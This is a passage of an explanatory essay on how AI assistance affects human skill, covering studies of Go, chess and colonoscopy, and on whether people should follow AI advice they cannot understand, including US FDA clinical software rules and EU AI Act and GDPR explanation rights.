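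Much of this change does not show up in scores achieved with the AI's help. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who scores 70 alone and 82.2 with the AI, slipped to 60 alone but still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates. Their score with the AI would fall only to 79.6. To detect a lasting effect, researchers have to test people without the AI, ideally weeks or months after they last used it, and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

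### Go players after AlphaGo

Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, has a long record of decisions that people made without help. Professionals train with AI programs but may not use them during matches. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, with moves that many experts found strange.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They measured how much each move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning compared with the move KataGo, a superhuman program, would have chosen. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the victory of AlphaGo, an earlier program.

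Players probably improved partly by memorising the programs' openings, but memorisation can't easily explain all of the improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the line the program rated best.

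Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, according to the regression estimates, the difference was only about 0.1 points. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their play. The data are also consistent with players becoming stronger first, which then allowed them to experiment.

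In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied the first thirty moves of 24,973 Go games played from 2015 to 2019. They compared moves made before and after the February 2017 release of a version of Leela, the first publicly available program stronger than any human. Before the release, each professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. Afterwards, this loss was about 0.76 points smaller, an improvement of 30.5%. The release of a much weaker program in 2015 led to no such improvement.

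In both studies, an AI program judged the quality of the moves, so a player who imitated such programs would score well. Game results don't depend on a program's judgement. Choi and colleagues found that players under 27, who improved more than older ones, won 53.1% of their games against older players before the release and 58.5% afterwards. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that the release raised younger players' chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points.

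Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and some changes in the game had started earlier. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fate of one group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. Professionals now play more entangled positions, but the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Players still make more errors as fights accumulate, while strong engines' error rates stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter complex positions without learning to handle them as well as an engine does.

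Chess players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until the late 1980s. Gaessler and Piezunka used this difference to study more than 20,000 players, and found that access to a computer sped up learning, especially for weaker players. But players who trained with computers were worse at spotting and exploiting human mistakes, because the computers didn't make the same ones.

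### Watching the moves or questioning the program

AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. Later programs let players enter any position and see the estimated chance of winning after each move, as well as how the program would respond to a different move. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used this sequence to study which kind of information helped players. They compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with the choices of Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017.

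The difference in quality between the professionals' moves and the program's hardly changed between AlphaGo's victory and that release, but it shrank markedly afterward. The professionals improved mainly in the first 50 moves, with no visible change from move 51 to move 140. Those who could not study with the programs because they were doing military service did not improve.

Choi and colleagues date the improvement slightly earlier, to the February 2017 release of Leela, which also showed its evaluations. Both studies find that players improved after they could query a program themselves, while seeing a superhuman player's moves seems to have taught them little.

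The 2020 study describes this as evidence for explainable AI, because players could see the program's "reasoning process". But a chance of winning and a list of likely replies don't explain why a move is good, so players had to work that out by trying alternatives and comparing the results. They could also get feedback on any number of positions, including mistakes from their own games, whereas AlphaGo's games were a fixed collection. This extra feedback might have improved their play even if the evaluations taught them nothing about how the program reasons. Soldiers may also have had less time to study Go by any method.

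### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A more direct way to learn from a strong program is to find an idea in it that people lack and then teach it. Schut and colleagues, whose chess study introduced the queen move to c1, developed a method for finding such ideas in AlphaZero's neural network. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines that it had considered, and looked for a list of weights, *v*, that satisfied

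*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where the plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign a weaker one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a score for how strongly the idea is present. Among all the weights that met this condition, the method chose those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero and keeps the idea simple. For ideas about preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

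This produced many candidate ideas, which the researchers filtered in two ways:

1. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each idea, and kept the idea only if this version then found AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They checked whether the idea was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from games between strong humans. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

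The researchers then taught some of the remaining ideas to the four grandmasters mentioned earlier, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each worked on three or four ideas and saw AlphaZero's calculated lines, without any explanation in words. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move in a first set of positions, before studying its answers, and in a new set afterwards:

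| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Positions in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In total, these percentages represent 13 of 52 correct answers before and 24 of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster got one more position right.

One of the ideas combined improving White's pieces with restricting Black's. In one position, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a particular square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's defences, then retreated it to that square. This grandmaster solved none of the four positions on the idea before studying and two of four afterwards. Another idea involved valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position on this idea before studying, but missed it in another afterwards.

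The grandmasters may have learned something more general than these ideas, such as to consider moves they would usually dismiss. The researchers checked for this in the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The final positions might also have been easier than the first ones. The study did not measure whether the grandmasters still used the ideas months later.

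The experiment suggests that experts can learn from advice they didn't understand at first, even if no one explains it. The participants had to try each position themselves before they saw AlphaZero's answer, so they could learn its ideas and still get practice.

### Help on demand

Learners who can ask for the answer at any time may skip that practice. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this with more than 200 chess club members, who trained on an app for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, an overview of the project, describes the two randomly assigned groups. In both, the app alerted students to critical positions without revealing the best move, and showed them that move afterwards if they had missed it. One group could also press a button to see the best move whenever they wanted.

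In tests without AI, students with the button improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference persisted in tests several weeks after training. Both groups improved, so the button slowed learning but didn't destroy existing skill. Every student received alerts, so the experiment can't show how either group would have compared with students who had no AI.

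The students with the button played better during training, so anyone comparing the two versions by results in the app would at first have preferred the one that taught students less. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, reports that these students' requests for help rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last. In interviews, students said they knew this would hurt their learning.

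They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using the button made success feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%. By this rough calculation, playing fewer games accounts for less than half of the difference between the groups, and learning less in each game accounts for the rest.

The harm came mainly from requests for help with problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Asking about positions that were trivial or far too hard had little effect. This fits the idea that people learn by struggling with problems they can just about solve. But students chose when to ask, so the experiment provides weaker evidence on this point than on the effect of having the button. Both beginners and strong players relied on the button too much. Students who had spent more hours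 a week on chess before the experiment were harmed less by having the button, though they still learned less than similar students without it.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a trial with high-school mathematics students. Students who had practised with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 17% worse after losing it than students who had never had it. A second version of the tool, designed as a tutor, largely avoided this harm. Cash, Kelly and colleagues explain in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026) that the tutor probed what students knew instead of giving them answers. Its users did no worse on the later test than students without AI, but that doesn't show that they learned more than they would have from ordinary practice.

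According to a summary by aimodels44 (2026), *AI Assistants Can Quietly Kill Skill Growth*, the study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* showed that AI can raise developers' immediate output while reducing their long-term competence. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides programmers' requests for AI help while they solve problems. Its users' scores for retained knowledge rose by an average of 1.9, compared with 0.3 for users of a baseline tool. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have just pasted in the code and copied the response. Participants' ratings of their own self-regulation did not differ between the tools, so asking people whether they use AI carefully might have missed the benefit.

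### Colonoscopy before and after AI

An expert losing a skill is different from a learner never acquiring it. The best-known evidence of experts losing skills comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Cash and colleagues describe. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they had the tool for some patients but not others, and they found adenomas in only 22.4% of those they examined without it.

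If this decline reflects lost skill, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients in every 100, which is serious. Cash and colleagues say that access to the AI "may have led to skill decay". But the study was observational, and its design allows several other explanations.

In the second period, patients were randomly assigned to be examined with or without AI, so researchers can fairly compare those two groups. But the reported decline is a change from the first period to the second, when the patients might have been healthier or the doctors busier. A group of similar doctors who never received the tool would have shown whether detection rates were falling anyway.

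The doctors also continued to examine some patients without AI, so losing much of their skill within three months would be surprisingly fast. They may instead have paid less attention after getting used to a system that pointed out what they missed. Patients would be harmed either way, but the remedies differ. An inattentive doctor might recover within days of losing the tool, while one who had lost the skill would need to practise again. Researchers could distinguish the two by withdrawing the AI completely and measuring how quickly detection rates recovered.

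### One skill or thinking in general

Cash and colleagues argue that the common suggestion in headlines that AI weakens thinking as a whole conflates skills with basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aircraft, through practice. They use basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, in almost every task. Cash and colleagues expect people who hand a skill over to AI entirely to learn it more slowly or lose it, but think these people's basic abilities will probably hold up better.

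Their main argument draws on research on cognitive training, which finds that people who practise memory or attention exercises get better at those exercises but improve little at anything else. If months of deliberate practice barely improve a basic ability, handing some tasks to a chatbot may not weaken it much. A driver who relies on satellite navigation might forget how to plan a route but still follow a conversation as well as before.

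The argument is plausible but indirect, because an ability that is hard to improve may still decline. Training studies also add some exercises to people's ordinary lives, whereas someone who uses AI for most of their reading, writing and planning removes a great deal of mental effort over many years. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and that very long use of AI, or use in early childhood, might also have effects. They say it is far too early to be certain.

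People who use AI can also learn less without any decline in their basic abilities. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned about a topic from either a search engine or an AI and then wrote advice for a friend without help. Those who had used the AI spent less time learning, knew less about the topic and gave advice that readers found less helpful. They had committed less to memory, but nothing suggests that their ability to remember had become worse.

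None of the studies above tests basic abilities over years of AI use, so they can't settle the dispute. A fall in chess scores or adenoma detection is evidence only about skill at chess or colonoscopy. To show a general decline, researchers would have to find, for example, that people who had used AI for writing also did worse on unrelated tests of memory and attention than comparable people who had not.

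### How long the effects take to appear

Some effects may also take longer to appear than most experiments last. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes research that tracked students' results before and after they started using AI and compared them with the results of students who hadn't yet started. After six months, homework scores were 18% higher and students spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64. Scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Results in high-stakes entrance exams fell by a similar amount, but the full decline took about two years to appear.

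These figures are less reliable than those from the chess clubs, because students reported when they had started using AI, and nobody assigned them to use it. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, but students who were already struggling may have started using AI earlier. Still, if the study is right about the timing of the effect on entrance exams, a randomised experiment that ended after one term would have missed much of it.

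The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that a person who only reviews an AI's work gradually loses the expertise needed to review it. For example, a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may become less able to notice a missing clause. To help professionals preserve their skills, the article proposes formally requiring them to practise without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot.

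No one knows how much practice would be enough, and Cash and colleagues list the frequency of refresher training among the open questions. Patients or clients may also get worse decisions while people practise without AI. A hospital could limit this harm by having its radiologists practise on old scans with known diagnoses. To learn how much practice they need, it could randomly vary how often they practise and test them all without AI a year later.

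## Whether to follow advice one cannot understand

Even a radiologist who keeps up their skills by practising without AI will sometimes get an AI diagnosis that they can neither explain nor check. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to follow such advice, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written rules about it.

### The case for deference

The argument for following the advice has three premises:

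1. The AI has been right more often than the person on cases like this one.
2. The person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they can't improve on its record by overriding it.
3. When the aim is to get the right answer, it is reasonable to follow the source that is more likely to be right.

Bjerring and Busch conclude in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI surpasses doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors will have a duty to align their verdicts with the AI's unless something outweighs that duty.

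Doctors already prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

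But the comparison with drugs sets a high standard for AI. Drug companies test drugs on patients, usually against an alternative, and regulators approve them for particular conditions. An AI's accuracy on old scans is weaker evidence. A trial that compared patients' health with and without the AI, on the task it will perform, would be closer to a drug trial. Unlike a drug, an AI can also change after approval, since a software update can make it get cases wrong that it used to get right.

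Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust in opaque systems with a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, hospital staff can trust the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates, without following the calculation, if they have good evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds of evidence:

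- comparisons of the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field.

They argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. To make an opaque model understandable, developers often build a second program to describe it. Users then need a reason to believe that description, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect.

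This objection doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly. Durán and Jongsma report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for replacing black-box models with interpretable ones in sensitive fields such as medicine. They reply that this might defeat the purpose of using AI, but it would do so only if interpretable models were much less accurate.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. These tools use a few facts, such as age and criminal record, and one widely used American tool simply adds up points for nine factors. The evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods is mixed. Rudin's position is therefore strong for bail decisions, where an opaque model offers little gain in accuracy.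 It is weaker for scans, because machine learning has its largest advantage on images, sound and text.

### What a good record leaves out

An AI's overall record may not apply to the case at hand. Suppose an AI is right about 904 of 1,000 patients. It is right about 874 (92%) of the 950 who have never had lung surgery, but only 30 (60%) of the 50 who have. A doctor who is right 80% of the time in both groups should follow the AI for the 950 but not for the 50, which would raise the total to 914. Durán and Jongsma accept that a system's reliability can also vary between hospitals, and give the example of IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, in New York and Copenhagen.

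A system can also have an accurate record on a different question from the one its user is deciding. For example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were less likely to die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

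Critics of opaque AI cite this case in arguing for models that people can read, since a doctor would notice that asthma lowered the risk score. Defenders conclude that an AI should be tested on the exact decision it will support and used for nothing else. Testing is more reliable when a misleading pattern looks plausible to doctors, but reading the model may reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for.

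Advice can also depend on values that the person would reject. Suppose a patient may have a dangerous blood clot, and the treatment can cause bleeding. Let *p* be the probability that the clot is dangerous, *B* the benefit of treating a dangerous clot, and *H* the harm of treating a harmless one. Treatment is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

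If the harm for one patient is a quarter of the benefit, the threshold is 20%. For a patient who bleeds easily, the harm might equal the benefit, which raises the threshold to 50%. At a probability of 35%, only the first patient should have the treatment. An AI that displays only "treat" doesn't show which threshold it used. The same problem arises when a court's software labels a defendant "high risk".

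The doctor can solve this problem without understanding the model. If the AI shows the probability, doctor and patient can apply their own threshold. Durán and Jongsma similarly suggest that an AI list several treatments with their risks, so that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering than living longer can choose accordingly. They also distinguish between trusting a result and being justified in acting on it. If a reliable AI predicts that a premature baby will develop a serious infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both doctors can accept the prediction and be acting for the baby's safety.

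### Answering to the people affected

Someone who follows unexplained advice may be unable to justify the decision to the person it affects. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes how Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers and identify some for dismissal. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, adjusting their behaviour to meet them, and challenging mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the job market. The explanation should give the main rules and the reasons for them, but needn't describe every calculation, and free expert help should be available to people who need it. But if a decision can impose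 serious harm or deny an entitlement, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply.

An Australian welfare program shows how useful a general explanation can be. To find people who had received too much money, it divided their yearly income evenly across the weeks of the year. People with seasonal work therefore appeared to have a steady income even in weeks when they had earned little or nothing, and many received false debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge these debts without knowing how the program had processed their own case.

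Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases people have no such right, because an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to protect them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right. In the Australian case, an audit that compared the debts with people's actual fortnightly earnings could also have found the fault. But someone has to order an audit, and people who understand the rule can demand one.

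Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe the people they judge a duty of proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate it. On this view, a manager who dismisses a teacher because of such a system's score may wrong the teacher even if the score is accurate.

### The charge of a double standard

Human experts can't fully explain their judgements either. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to say how, and other doctors act on the report. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding how the machines work.

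*When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that human expertise is opaque, but argues that a colleague can answer questions and be held to account. This difference matters even if the colleague's stated reasons are rationalisations. A radiologist can point to a shadow that another doctor can inspect, or reconsider after hearing that the patient has a metal implant. A language model can also answer questions, but earlier experiments showed that its reasons may persuade people whether or not its answer is right.

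A hospital can test an AI program on thousands of cases before using it, which it cannot do with a newly hired doctor. But a fault in the program may affect patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit mostly affects that doctor's own patients. It is therefore reasonable to require more testing of an AI than of a doctor, without requiring the AI to explain its advice better than a doctor can.

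### A doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis

Suppose a patient arrives at hospital short of breath. The doctor examines the patient, looks at a scan of the lungs and finds no clot. An AI reports a small clot but gives no explanation. On scans like this, the doctor is right 85% of the time and the AI 92%, and their errors are independent.

In 1,000 such cases, only the AI would be right in 138 and only the doctor in 68. The AI would therefore be right in 67% of their disagreements, so the argument for deference succeeds if the doctor knows nothing else.

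But the doctor may be unusually sure about this patient. Suppose that when they feel this sure, they are right 97% of the time. If the AI is still right in 92% of those cases, the doctor is right in 74% of disagreements and should keep their own diagnosis. However, scans that are easy for the doctor may also be easy for the AI. If the AI is right on 98% of them, the doctor is right in only 40% of disagreements and should defer to the AI. A hospital could measure these rates, but the doctor can't work them out from the disagreement alone.

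An AI's stated confidence may not help a doctor decide whether to follow its advice. *The Deception of Certainty* discusses cases where a medical finding contradicts an AI's output and the doctor can't validate that output. The AI and the doctor may each report 80% confidence, but a neural network can be overconfident, so its 80% may mean something different from the doctor's. The doctor also can't compare reasons with the AI, as they could with a colleague.

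The doctor can still gather more evidence before choosing, for example by asking a colleague to read the scan. This takes little time, and a missed clot can be fatal. The colleague should read the scan without seeing the doctor's answer or the AI's, as in the hybrid confirmation tree.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, consider a harder version of the case, in which everyone agrees that the patient has a small clot. The patient also has a history of intestinal bleeding and kidney disease. A hypothetical AI with a record comparable to that of doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who seems stable and is afraid of bleeding. Medical guidelines don't settle which option is better for small clots like this one.

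Pozzi and colleagues reject any fixed rule for cases where a doctor and an AI disagree. Always deferring to the AI or always overruling it would discard either what the doctor has learned from the patient or what the AI has learned from similar cases. A second opinion would take time and might add a third recommendation. They suggest the doctor could treat the AI's advice as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps choose a shorter course of blood thinners.

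Reconsidering is sensible, but a compromise isn't safer just because it lies between two recommendations. A short course may be too little for a patient who needs the full treatment, and it adds a risk of bleeding without any benefit for a patient who needs none. The doctor needs to find out why the recommendations differ. If the AI had no information about the patient's bleeding history, the doctor has a good reason to discount its advice, but if it had already taken that history into account, discounting the advice would count the history twice.

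People often know something the AI doesn't, but they don't always use it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi represent a risk tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts, and a judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Here *U* is useful information the tool lacks, such as a defendant's remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Overriding the tool helps only if the judge gains more from *U* than they lose to *ε*. Judges often override these tools, but there is little evidence about when this improves their decisions.

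### The US rule on clinical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical advice software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as those from diagnostic tests.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
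4. It is intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. The agency issued the current version on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs, and describe in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm.

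The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation. The agency won't enforce device requirements against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software for time-critical decisions may still fail the independent-review test, though the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the FDA also considers how automated the software is.

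The rule allows opaque advice, since software that fails any of the criteria can still reach doctors as a regulated device. The AI that found a clot would have to be regulated this way however well it explained its findings, because it analyses scans. This arrangement is sensible if doctors can check the exempt software's advice and regulators test the rest.

But the recommended labelling may not let doctors check a particular recommendation. A description of how developers validated an algorithm can show whether they tested it on similar patients, but not whether it is right about this patient. A doctor who relies on such a description is trusting the software's record. That is consistent with the argument for deference, but the exemption is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

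### The EU's rules on oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and many AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much, and interpret their output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system.

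The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

Article 86, which was also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, lets people affected by a decision ask whoever used the AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the listed high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient could use this right if software ranked them in emergency triage, which is a listed use. The right doesn't cover diagnostic software that is high-risk only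 because it is a medical device.

People may also have rights under the EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this created a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did. The case, C-203/22, arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month following an automated credit check.

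The court held that the person was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

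This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but it can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In an earlier case, from 2023, the court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

### What people can do with these rights

These rules give different people different kinds of help, and each leaves a practical problem unsolved:

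| Rule | Who it helps | What they should be able to do | What may still be difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software exemption | Health professionals | Review the basis of a recommendation | Finding time to review it, and telling whether it is right |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing an AI | Interpret and override its output | Knowing when an override would help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Learn the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Checking whether the AI's output was right |
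| GDPR, as applied in C-203/22 | People affected by an automated decision | Learn how their data led to the result | Knowing which changes would really help them |

Even if nobody understands a model, a company can run it again with different inputs and tell an applicant how different data would have changed their score. But the answer may be poor guidance. If a credit model gives higher scores to people who have kept the same phone number for years, keeping a number longer might raise an applicant's score without making them any more able to repay a loan. This is why Vredenburgh wants people to learn what causes good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, as well as which rules the institution applies.

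The power to override an AI is also of limited use to someone who can't tell when the AI is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues point out that rules on human oversight don't specify when people should use this power, and that using it can do harm. In 2015, for example, five people suffered serious injuries on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

People may also fail to override an AI when they should. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a study in which expert pathologists under time pressure abandoned correct assessments in favour of an AI's wrong ones. Under professional guidance, clinicians are responsible for decisions they make with AI, even when they can't realistically question its output. Doctors who routinely defer to AI may lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

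A hospital can make this responsibility more realistic by recording each disagreement between doctors and the AI and later checking who was right for each kind of patient. If doctors' overrides are right more often than wrong for patients who have had lung surgery, for example, the hospital can tell doctors to trust their own reading for those patients. Doctors would then have a reason to override the AI that they could give to a patient, even though nobody could explain how the AI reached its diagnosis.
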